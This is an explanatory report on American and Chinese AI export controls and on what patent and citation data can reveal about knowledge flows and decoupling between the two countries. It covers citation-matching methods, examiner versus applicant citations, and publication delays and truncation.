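# AI Export Controls and Technology Decoupling: What Patent and Citation Data Can and Cannot Show

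## What do AI export controls restrict, and how could they slow the spread of knowledge?

An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or users. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since 2019 the United States has applied them to leading Chinese technology companies, and since October 2022 to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the machines that make those chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the purpose is to keep Chinese companies short of the computing power needed for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. China also has export controls, and in October 2026 it proposed extending them to AI.

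These rules apply to shipments, services and user accounts, and their effect on ideas is harder to establish. A knowledge flow occurs when inventors or scientists in one country use ideas that originated in another. Decoupling is a decline in the ties between two countries' technology, in both directions. Researchers cannot observe knowledge flows directly, so they infer them from written records, chiefly patents and scientific papers. American export law does not restrict those published records, which complicates any attempt to use them to measure the controls' effects.

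### The American controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set licence requirements based on items, users and uses. The Commerce Control List identifies the items, including advanced AI chips, which are classified under 3A090. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. End-use controls require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted sale if the seller knows that the buyer plans to use the item for a specified purpose. BIS also announces how it will judge applications. Exporters can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore allow or block a trade by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

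The regulations cover information as well as objects. In the EAR, "technology" means information, such as a chip factory's process recipe, needed to develop, produce or use an item. Passing it to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this may require a licence if the technology is subject to the EAR and listed on the Commerce Control List.

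The controls that matter most for AI came in this order:

- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and designer of chips, on the Entity List with 68 of its affiliates. In 2020 it widened the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software.
- October 2022: BIS required licences to send advanced AI chips, and tools for making advanced chips, to China. It also forbade Americans to support advanced chip production there without a licence.
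- October 2023: BIS redrew the chip thresholds, after Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just below the old ones.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers for AI chips, with new controls on the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of certain models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* gave 15 May as the date from which exporters had to comply with most of it.
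- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Many accounts call this the rule's rescission, but Morrison Foerster dates the formal removal of most of its provisions to November 2026.
- September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, and suspended the extension that November. A later notice, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
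- January 2026: BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) attached conditions, among them that shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers receive.
- June 2026: the government barred foreign nationals from two models by the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It imposed the restriction on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).
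- November 2026: BIS brought remote access to AI chips under control from 19 November, and days later added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

The remote-access rule addresses a way around the chip rules, under which a Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing such arrangements into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach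 the threshold, in one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. The rule also introduced licence requirements for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

AI export controls have no single start date. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The restriction on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, and the H200 decision loosened one control in the same year that the remote-access rule tightened another. A researcher who compares the years before and after a control has to specify which control and for whom it was binding.

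### China's controls

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Prohibited technologies cannot leave the country and restricted ones need an export licence, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Chinese ministries last revised the catalogue in July 2025, adding technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

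On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 more technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. It also required exporters to register certain transfers at once, including sales of intellectual property to foreign buyers and licences to use Chinese technology abroad. The draft's tests for large models include training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or placing in the global top ten of certain rankings, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The proposed restrictions also cover design technologies for AI chips with stacked components, according to Global Times' *China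 adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft distinguishes between transferring a technology and selling access to it. A ministry spokesperson told the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers query it through an app or a programming interface would not. The ministries also propose to exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The Chinese draft would therefore treat published work much as the American regulations do.

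### Channels from a control to a loss of knowledge

Some knowledge comes from using a product. An engineer who works with an AI chip every day learns where it is slow or runs hot, and ideas for improving it tend to start from that experience. The same is true of software. After the Commerce Department put the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university, on the Entity List in 2020, the university lost its licences for MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations. Its staff could still read the published mathematics behind the program, but they could no longer build on the program itself.

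Other knowledge spreads through technical help. A chip factory needs the toolmaker's engineers to install a machine, tune it and find out why too many chips fail, and much of what these engineers know isn't written in any manual. The October 2022 restriction on support by Americans targets this kind of help and can limit it even when the factory already owns the machine.

Laboratories that design a chip together share drawings, test results and failed attempts long before they publish, and some of this may be controlled technology. A company or university that would need a licence for each exchange may prefer a partner at home. The rules on deemed exports have a similar effect on the knowledge that people carry with them. An American employer that needs a licence to assign a Chinese engineer to a controlled project may assign somebody else, and the Chinese engineer will then have learned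 less by the time he or she returns to China.

Export controls could also slow the spread of knowledge by making companies and researchers more cautious than the law requires. The directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) reports that the government had lifted part of the ban by 27 June. It lifted the rest after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable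 5 export restrictions* (2026). For those eighteen days, American customers were affected too, although the directive did not cover them. China's draft has also caused uncertainty. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, describes researchers at major Chinese laboratories asking whether it would stop them from training models on foreign-owned servers.

The Anthropic case concerns access to a product, and it does not show that scientists hold back from collaborating or from reading each other's work. Whether they do, and how much, cannot be learned from the text of the regulations. It requires evidence of how scientists behave, which is one reason researchers turn to patents.

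### Patents, citations and families

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time in the territory of the government that granted it. In return, the applicant must describe the invention, and the patent office publishes the description, usually eighteen months after the first application.

Suppose a company in Austin finds a way to cool the stacked memory on an AI chip. It applies for an American patent in March 2021 and for a Chinese patent on the same invention in February 2022. The two applications form a patent family. Later deadlines run from the date of the first application, March 2021, which is called the priority date. A company in Hangzhou then improves the cooling method and applies for a patent that refers to the Austin patent. This reference, called a citation, is a backward citation for the Hangzhou patent and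 a forward citation for the Austin patent. If an engineer in Austin and one in Hangzhou had developed the method together, the patent would name both, and researchers would count it as a joint invention.

Each count is a proxy for something slightly different. Citations of American patents in Chinese ones suggest that Chinese inventors build on American ideas. A patent family with members in both countries shows that a company thought protection in both was worth paying for, which is evidence about markets at least as much as about knowledge. A joint invention indicates that people worked together, so it is the closest measure of the exchanges that a licence requirement can interrupt.

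### A sanctioned firm may still read the patents

None of these published records needs an export licence. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, unclassified technology is generally outside the EAR once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, whether from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The section also exempts a manuscript that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of making it public. Some encryption software remains controlled even when published, as do files that let a machine produce firearms.

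BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* exempts technology in any patent or published application available from any patent office in the world. It also exempts an application that the inventor may file abroad under the rules of the US Patent and Trademark Office, so the Austin company needs no Commerce Department licence to seek its Chinese patent. An unpublished application may also be sent abroad for a foreign co-inventor's signature up to six months after the US filing. The exemption does not extend to the months of shared technical work behind the application.

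BIS withholds the exemption from the small class of patents under an invention secrecy order, which the government can place on an application for national security reasons. Such an order restricts publication and foreign filing, though some orders permit filing in up to 18 favoured countries, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024). While an order keeps an application unpublished, outsiders cannot cite it and studies of published patents cannot include it.

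The Entity List's licence requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR, and published patents are not subject to it. Huawei's engineers may therefore lawfully read any published American patent, and Huawei may cite it in its own applications, however well the controls work.

Export controls could reduce citations indirectly, by changing what engineers work on or whom they talk to. If Huawei loses access to a chip, its engineers may turn to different hardware, and their next patents would cover different problems and cite different documents. Or the American supplier's engineers may stop visiting, so Huawei loses contact with someone who would have pointed out a useful patent. In both cases a fall in citations would be indirect evidence of the control. In the first, Huawei's engineers may know American work just as well as before but no longer need it for what they now do.

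Export controls could raise patent citations as well as lower them, because a company that cannot buy a machine has more reason to study the patents that describe how it works. Citations could also fall with no change in knowledge, if a company preferred for legal or political reasons not to name American sources. And they could stay stable despite a serious loss of the unwritten know-how that engineers share on a factory floor.

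### Four separate questions

Research in this field bears on four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Did knowledge flows between the countries fall? Did the target's inventive output change, in the number or quality of its patents? Did the controls cause the change? Did the controls achieve what the government wanted?

Export controls can affect citations and patent counts in opposite ways. A company that loses its American suppliers may cite fewer American patents but file more of its own, because it now has to invent substitutes for what it used to buy. Judged by citations alone, the company would seem to be in trouble, even though its patent count would suggest it was thriving. Neither measure shows how well the substitutes work.

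For the question of cause, many researchers use a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change over time in a group that a policy affects against the change in a similar group that it does not. Take some invented figures. Chinese companies on the Entity List cited on average 10 American patents per application before their listing and 6 afterwards, a fall of 4. Similar companies that stayed off the list went from 9 to 8, a fall of 1. The estimated effect of the listing is the difference between the two changes:

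(6 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −3

The result assumes that the listed companies would have followed the same path as the others if BIS had left them alone, which nobody can test directly. That may be untrue if BIS picked companies that were already turning away from American technology, or if Chinese subsidies, which changed in the same years, went mainly to the listed companies. Caution beyond what the law requires also distorts the comparison. If the unlisted companies lost their one citation because they feared being listed, the true effect on the listed companies was a loss of 4 citations, and the method understates it by subtracting that one.

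Whether the controls met their strategic aim depends on what that aim was, and patents may be the wrong way to measure it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, judges American policy by computing power and uses no citation data. It projects that strict enforcement together with a halt to H200 sales would double the American lead over China in 2027, from 6 times as much computing power to 12 times. Under a more commercial approach, it projects that the lead would shrink from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production grows.

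Wessner, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Whether that counts as success depends on whether a government wanted a few years' delay or a permanent lead. Controls could achieve either result while Chinese patents kept citing American ones at the same rate, because a laboratory without enough chips to train its models can still read the same patents as everyone else.

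## What does a patent citation say about where an idea came from?

A patent citation is a legal reference to earlier work, known as prior art, that bears on whether an invention is new. Economists use citations to trace how knowledge spreads because inventors mostly improve on things they already know about. When the Hangzhou company's patent on cooling stacked memory cites the Austin company's, the Hangzhou engineers may have read the Austin patent or talked to somebody who had. They may also never have heard of it, because a lawyer or an examiner can add the citation after the engineers have finished.

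Much of the research concerns spillovers, meaning knowledge that benefits people who did not pay its full cost. Citations can't distinguish spillovers from knowledge that a company bought, for example through a licence. This distinction matters little for export controls, since both are knowledge flows. A bigger problem is choosing a baseline for comparison. So much of the relevant work is American that American companies would cite many American patents even if ideas travelled freely.

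### The matched-control test

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, dealt with the baseline by pairing every citing patent with a similar patent that did not cite. Their test had four steps:

1. They took two groups of American patents, 950 with application dates in 1975 and 1,450 from 1980.
2. They collected the later patents that cited these by the end of 1989, about 10,000 citations in all. They left out citations by the company that owned the original patent, since in those cases the knowledge had not left the company.
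3. For each citing patent they looked for a control patent in the same three-digit technology class, with an application date within a month, that did not cite the original.
4. They compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same country, state or metropolitan area as the original patent.

Singh and Marx (2012), in *Geographic Constraints on Knowledge Spillovers*, pooled the 1993 results and found that 68.0% of the citing patents came from the same country as the original patent, against 61.4% of the controls. The shares were 9.7% and 5.1% for states, and 6.6% and 1.7% for metropolitan areas. If location made no difference to citing, the two shares would be about equal at each level. A citing patent was almost four times as likely as its control to come from the same metropolitan area as the original, but only 1.1 times as likely to come from the same country.

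Home bias is the tendency to cite one's own country's patents more than their number or quality would predict. In the 1993 data it is 6.6 percentage points, the difference between 68.0% and 61.4%. Using the 68.0% alone as the measure would greatly overestimate it. Counts of Chinese patents that cite Chinese ones have the same problem, because they would grow with the number of Chinese patents even if Chinese inventors read as much American work as before. Researchers who study decoupling correct for this with the relative citation propensity, which adjusts citation rates for the number of patents available to cite.

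### The dispute over the controls

The test depends on how similar the controls are. Suppose one technology class covers both cold plates for chips and fans for server cabinets, and most makers of cold plates are in Austin. Patents on cold plates will cite each other, and many will come from Austin. If the controls are mostly fan patents from elsewhere, knowledge will appear to stay in Austin when inventors are only citing the work closest to their own.

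Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, made this objection and repeated the test with much finer subclasses. They began with 2,724 patents issued in January 1976 and 18,551 patents that cited them. In their strictest version, the control also had to share a subclass with the original patent. The state and metropolitan effects disappeared, but the country effect remained. But with the finer match, they could not find a control for more than two-thirds of their patents, and they based their main result on only 2,122 controls.

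Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, who ran the 1993 test, replied the same year in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2005). They saw no systematic evidence that finer subclasses produce closer technological matches, and they objected to the small sample. Losing most of the sample also risks bias, because the patents that find a match may be unusual. Both sides suggested a regression that accounts for technological similarity at several levels at once.

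Two later studies used far more data. *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013) measured the distance between inventors' home towns instead of using state and city boundaries. Citations within the United States clustered geographically in about a third of 360 technology classes, even with the finer controls. In more than a tenth of the classes they were unusually spread out, so a test that pools all classes can miss the clustering. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated both the 1993 test and the stricter version, using all eligible patents from 1976 instead of one month's. Thompson and Fox-Kean's result held for 1976. Under the strictest match, the state effect was less than one percentage point, while the country effect was about five.

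The evidence for home bias between countries therefore held up, though the size of the bias depends on the control patents used. That choice matters when comparing American and Chinese AI patents. If Chinese companies patent mostly in computer vision and American ones mostly in chip design, the two groups will cite each other little, even if they know each other's work well. Matching patents on "AI" as a single field will make this difference in specialization look like a barrier to knowledge.

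### National borders and distance

Two inventors in the same country usually live closer together than two inventors in different countries, so what looks like a border effect could simply be distance. Singh and Marx used a regression to tell them apart. They modelled the probability that one patent cites another as

Pr(citation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−xβ))

where x describes the pair of patents (whether the inventors share a country, state or metropolitan area, how many miles separate them, how similar the technologies are, how many years lie between the patents) and β holds the weight that the regression gives to each of these.

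Citations are so rare that a random sample of patent pairs would contain almost none. Singh and Marx therefore kept all 4.0 million citations that 631,586 patents by American companies received from other organisations, and added 9.7 million pairs without a citation. They weighted each added pair by the number of pairs it represented. For example, if they picked one patent from 92 eligible ones to form a pair, that pair counted 92 times.

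The national border still mattered after accounting for distance. The estimated probability that a later patent would cite an American patent from the late 1970s was 5.0 in a million if the later patent was also American and 3.5 in a million if it was foreign, a ratio of 1.42. For patents from 2000 to 2004, that ratio was higher, at 1.66, while the ratio for state borders fell from 1.38 to 1.15 over the same period.

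Kwon and colleagues found the same growth in home bias by the matching method. They followed patents with American inventors from four years, counting citations over roughly the next ten:

| Year of the cited American patents | Citing patents from the US | Controls from the US, broad match | Controls from the US, strictest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 66.4% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| 1986 | 71.2% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
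| 1996 | 77.0% | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| 2006 | 78.0% | 52.8% | 58.1% |

Foreign inventors were producing a growing share of comparable patents but a shrinking share of the citations to American ones. They supplied 34% of the citations to the 1976 patents and 42% of the broadly matched control patents. For the 2006 patents, those shares were 22% and 47%. The pattern also held among the most cited tenth of patents, which suggests that a decline in patent quality does not explain it. Among six industries, the gap for the 2006 patents was widest in electronics, the industry closest to the chip export controls, where 69% of citing patents but only 40% of the most strictly matched control patents came from the United States.

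These data end in May 2015, four years before the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. They combine all foreign countries, so they do not show how China's citations changed. But they show that foreign inventors' relative use of American patents, as measured by citations, was already falling long before the recent controls. A study that finds a fall after 2019 needs to show that it was faster than the earlier trend.

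The trend may also be partly an artefact of patent data. Singh and Marx could not rule out that American inventors had become more specialised in ways that the technology classes do not capture. The effect of a border can also depend on the kind of document being cited. *Spreading the Word* (Belenzon and Schankerman, 2010) found that American state borders limited citations to universities' patents but not to their scientific publications, although distance limited both. If the border simply kept people from learning about a university's research, it should have reduced citations to the publications too.

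### Asking inventors

A more direct check is to ask inventors whether they knew of the patents that theirs cite. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty surveyed inventors who had received patents in 1993. They asked each inventor about three earlier patents. The inventor's patent cited two of them. The third was an uncited placebo from the same technology class and year as one of the cited patents. The questionnaire presented all three as cited. The survey drew 166 full or partial responses from these inventors, along with 214 from inventors whose patents had been cited.

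The inventors knew the cited patents better than the placebos, though often not well. They reported high familiarity with 28% of the cited patents and low familiarity with just under half. More than 80% of the answers about the placebos were at the bottom of the scale. About 38% of respondents learned of the cited invention before or while developing their own. About a third learned of it only when their own invention was essentially complete, often while preparing the patent application, and slightly fewer had not heard of it before the survey.

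About 18% of respondents had communicated directly with the cited inventor or seen a presentation or demonstration. Another 18% had heard of the invention by word of mouth or read the patent. Direct exchange, which an export licence requirement can interrupt, therefore accounts for a small share of citations.

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the answers pointed to a fairly clear spillover, another quarter to a possible one and about half to none. They argued that citations are noisy but still usable in large numbers, for instance to compare flows between countries. That is reasonable if the noise stays about the same. Suppose a company's patents each contain 10 American citations, and half are informative, meaning they reflect something its engineers learned. If the total falls to 8 and the share stays at half, the informative citations fall from 5 to 4. But if lawyers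 add more references and the informative share drops to a third, the company can still cite 10 American patents while the informative citations fall from 5 to about 3. A survey of patents from 1993 can't show whether the share has since changed.

### Who adds the citations

Since 2001, American patents have marked which references the examiner added. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman used these marks in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (2006) and found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent and every citation on 40% of patents. A study that treats all citations as evidence of what inventors knew therefore counts many documents that the inventors may never have seen.

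Examiner citations can also serve as a benchmark, because examiners look for the closest earlier work wherever it comes from, so their citations should reflect where that work is. If applicants cite their own country more than examiners do, the excess is better evidence that knowledge spreads more easily within a country. *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson, 2006) compared both kinds of citation within the same patents and found that applicants' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' to match the citing patent's country.

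Singh and Marx found a larger difference. Among citations to American patents from 2000 to 2004, 85.4% of applicant citations came from American patents, compared with 57.1% of their controls. The figures for examiner citations were 60.3% and 54.2%. In the full regression, sharing a country multiplied the odds of an applicant citation by about 2.1 but had no statistically detectable effect on examiner citations, so home bias in American patents comes almost entirely from applicants.

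This supports the view that inventors know more about work done in their own country. However, the "inventor" citations in these data include everything the applicant's side submits, and the applicant's lawyers often compile the list. Jeffrey Kuhn, Kenneth Younge and Alan Marco found in *Patent Citations Reexamined* (2020) that a small minority of American applications now generate a large majority of citations, and that citing and cited patents have become much less technologically similar. Some applicants submit hundreds of references, and law firms can copy a list from one application to the next. If those applicants are mostly American and mostly cite American patents, their long lists would increase home bias in the data even if inventors knew no more about domestic work. Long lists also give a few companies great influence over an average. A researcher can guard against this by measuring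 the share of patents with at least one Chinese citation, or by checking whether the result holds without the longest lists.

Citations also miss knowledge that inventors did use. In *Lens or Prism?* (2013), Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen matched companies' patents to a survey in which the companies' research laboratories reported how they used research from universities and other public sources. Patent citations captured knowledge from published sources fairly well, but tended to miss knowledge that companies gained through private channels, such as contract research, or used in their own basic research. References to scientific papers were a better measure of companies' use of public research than references to patents. Applicants may also omit patents that they built on, sometimes deliberately.

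For export controls, the serious gap is that patent citations miss knowledge shared privately, because that is how an American toolmaker's engineers help a Chinese chip factory.

### Citing rules in the United States, Europe and China

US patent applicants and their lawyers must tell the patent office about any prior art they know of that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent, but they don't have to search for it. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately withheld such prior art, so lawyers have good reason to disclose too much. The examiner then searches independently and adds more references.

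At the European Patent Office, applicants should describe the background art they know of and preferably cite documents for it, but the penalty for leaving something out is much weaker. Most citations in European data come from the search reports that the office's examiners write, which usually contain a short list of the most relevant documents. A European patent can therefore have far fewer citations than the American patent in the same family, even though the inventors knew the same things when they made the invention.

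China's rules are closer to Europe's. Under the Chinese Patent Law, applicants who request a full examination are expected to supply reference materials from before the filing date. The implementing regulations call for a description of the background art, with citations where possible. China has no close equivalent of the American penalty. The front page of a granted Chinese patent lists the documents the examiner used for comparison, so the examiner's share of those references is essentially 100%. Applicants' own references appear in the description, and the examiner's share of all references combined depends on how many of these a database extracts. A study of Chinese citations therefore has to specify which references it counts.

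Suppose that the Hangzhou company files its cooling patent in China and does not mention the Austin patent. An examiner in Beijing searches for similar inventions, finds the Austin patent and cites it. The citation shows for certain only that the examiner found the Austin patent relevant. The Hangzhou engineers may have studied that patent closely or reached the same idea independently, but a researcher who finds the citation in a database may count it as Chinese use of American knowledge.

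Now the Hangzhou company applies for an American patent on the same invention. Its American lawyer knows what the Beijing examiner found and must disclose it if it is material. The Austin patent then appears in the American records as an applicant citation. A researcher following Thompson or Singh and Marx would take that citation as evidence of what the inventors knew. Restricting a study to applicant citations therefore removes only some of the examiners' influence.

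The Austin company's patent family also includes a Chinese patent on the invention, which the Beijing examiner may find easier to cite. If the researcher classifies cited patents by the office that issued them, that citation will count as Chinese. It will count as American only if the researcher goes by where the inventors live or where the family was first filed. When patents are classified by issuing office, Chinese citations to American patents could fall simply because more American inventions were available in Chinese.

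Changes in how examiners search can mislead in the same way. Better machine translation may help Chinese examiners find more American documents, which would look like closer ties between the two countries. A larger stock of Chinese patents may let them find what they need without looking abroad, which would look like decoupling. Either could happen without any change in what Chinese engineers read.

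Examiner citations are still useful because they show which earlier inventions are technically close to a new one. A fall in examiner citations to American patents could mean that Chinese inventors had moved into fields with less American work. That would be evidence about the direction of Chinese technology, but only indirect evidence of what Chinese inventors had learned from Americans.

### Citations and learning can move separately

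Changes in patent law can affect both how soon and how often patents are cited. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) compares a million patents from the three years before and the three years after a US reform that made the patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing. The average wait for follow-on citations fell by 12 to 20%, and the number within ten years of disclosure rose by 4 to 19%. Some of this was probably real learning, since rivals could read about inventions sooner. But a researcher who did not know about the reform could attribute the increase to another policy from the same years.

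Raw citation counts are also very hard to compare over time because the number of patents and citations per patent change, as Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001) warned in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*. One remedy they proposed was to divide a patent's citations by the average for similar patents. This helps when citing increases everywhere, but it doesn't correct for a change in how only Chinese examiners or only American lawyers cite.

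The table lists ways in which citations to American patents and Chinese inventors' learning from American work can move separately.

| What happens | Citations to American patents | Learning from American work |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese examiners get better tools for searching English documents | Rise | Unchanged |
| Lawyers submit longer lists of references to be safe | Rise | Unchanged |
| The number of Chinese patents grows, with the same reading habits per inventor | Total rises | Unchanged per inventor |
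| Chinese examiners cite the Chinese version of an American patent | Fall, if researchers classify by issuing office | Unchanged |
| A company avoids naming American sources for political reasons | Fall | Unchanged |
| The newest patents have had little time to collect citations | Appear to fall | Unchanged |
| An American toolmaker's engineers stop visiting a Chinese factory | Little or no change | Falls |
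| Chinese engineers learn from American software or conversations and cite no patent | Little or no change | Rises |
| Chinese engineers begin to study American patents that examiners were already citing | Little or no change | Rises |

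## How soon can patent data register a new export control?

When a company first applies to patent an invention in the month after an export control, the application usually stays secret for about 18 months. Applications for the same invention in other countries can take more than a year longer to appear, and citations come later still. Engineers also need time to respond to a control before they have anything to patent. Four years after the October 2022 chip rules, much of the evidence a patent study would need has yet to appear.

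### From first filing to grant

China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), publishes an application promptly after 18 months if it passes a preliminary check, according to CNIPA's *What is the earlier publication?* (2014). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) also waits 18 months, counting from the earliest filing date that the applicant claims.

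Under the Paris Convention, a company has 12 months after filing its first patent application for an invention to apply in other countries and keep the original filing date. It can apply directly in each country or file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which has 159 member states. According to *Protecting your Inventions Abroad*, a guide by the UN agency WIPO, a PCT applicant usually has 30 months from the original filing date to take the application to national patent offices. Those offices then decide whether to grant patents.

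Examination adds years to the delay. The USPTO's director told a House subcommittee that in February 2026 the average US application waited 22.2 months for the examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final outcome (Squires, *Statement of John A. Squires*, 2026). In China, applicants choose when to request examination, and Article 35 of the patent law allows them three years from filing to do so (China Daily, *Patent Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2014).

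### A worked example

Suppose the October 2022 rules cut the Hangzhou company off from the most advanced AI chips. Its engineers find a way to spread a training run over many weaker chips, and the company files for a Chinese patent on 15 March 2023. It then seeks an American patent through the PCT, waiting until the deadline for each step.

| Date | Event | What becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023 | First filing in China | Nothing |
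| 15 March 2024 | Last day for the PCT application | Nothing |
| Mid-September 2024 | China publishes the application | The invention |
| 19 September 2024 | Earliest PCT publication | The search report, with the first examiner citations |
| 15 September 2025 | Deadline to enter the USPTO | Nothing new yet |
| Late December 2025 | Earliest American publication | The US counterpart |
| 15 March 2026 | Last day to request examination in China | Chinese examiner's citations follow later |
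| About July 2027 | First response from the American examiner | American examiner's first citations, in the application file |
| September 2027 | Three years after Chinese publication | The window for forward citations closes |
| About January 2028 | Final American decision | If granted, the patent with its full list of citations |

The PCT date is the first Thursday after the 18 months end, following the rule in xepc.eu's *Finding out when an international application will be published* (2018). The American publication date allows for the roughly 14 weeks the USPTO needs once an application is complete. The examination dates run from the company's entry into the USPTO and assume that the February 2026 averages hold.

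In December 2026 a researcher could therefore find the invention, its American counterpart and the international search report, but probably no citations from an American examiner. Many databases take American citations from granted patents, so they would have no American citations for this invention until 2028.

The company could have applied directly to the USPTO in March 2024. The American counterpart would then have appeared in September 2024, 15 months earlier than by the PCT route, and a final decision would have come around July 2026. If many Chinese companies switched from direct applications to the PCT, the American counterparts of their applications would therefore seem to disappear from the data for over a year, even if every company still wanted American protection.

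Forward citations take longest to appear because the citing inventions go through the same delays. If a rival reads the Hangzhou application in September 2024 and improves on it, the rival's own application also takes 18 months to be published. A count of citing applications published by September 2027 therefore covers only inventions first filed by March 2026, the first half of the three-year window. A count of citing American patents at grant covers even less, mainly applications from the first eight months, because an application takes 27.9 months on average to reach an outcome. A researcher who wants every citing invention first filed within the three years has to wait until March 2029 for the last of them to be published.

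### How truncation creates a false decline

Truncation is the undercount of recent patents, which may not have been published yet, and of recent citations, which have had little time to accumulate. Suppose that Chinese companies file patent applications for 1,000 chip inventions every year, spread evenly over the months, and that a researcher downloads all published applications at the end of 2024. The download contains all 1,000 inventions from each of 2021 and 2022, but only about 500 from 2023, because applications from the second half of that year are still secret, and almost none from 2024. A chart of these counts would show a collapse just after the October 2022 rules, even though the number of filings stayed the same.

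*The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) found this pattern in a standard database of American patents that ended in 2006. The number of patents, sorted by application year, peaked in 2001 and then dropped steeply, while the actual number of applications kept rising. The drop came from applications that the USPTO had not yet granted. The effect on citations was larger. The average patent from 1992 to 2006 had only a third as many citations as the average patent from 1975 to 1991.

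Recent AI patents are especially likely to be undercounted, because computer patents had the longest wait between application and grant of the technology classes that Lerner and Seru compared. When they checked the 2006 database against data running to 2012, they also found that companies with a high market value and heavy research spending relative to sales had lost more patents and citations to truncation. Their sample was American, but suppose a similar pattern holds in China. If companies on the Entity List are larger and do more research than companies off it, truncation alone could make the listing seem to have reduced their patenting.

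Missing data from early years can also create a false trend. A 2023 paper by Park and colleagues reported that patents had become less disruptive, meaning that later patents were less likely to cite them without also citing their predecessors. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) attributes that result mainly to the omission of all citations to patents from before 1976. This omission removed most of the predecessors of a patent from 1980, making it look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues also left out citations to published applications. Those citations matter for recent AI work because a new American invention may exist only as an application when a Chinese patent cites it.

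### Corrections and where they fail

The simplest correction is a fixed citation window. The researcher counts only the citations each patent receives in, say, its first three years, so that patents from 2015 and 2020 have the same amount of time to collect them. This discards most of the information, since early citations are a small share of the eventual total, and it assumes that citing patents take equally long to appear in every period.

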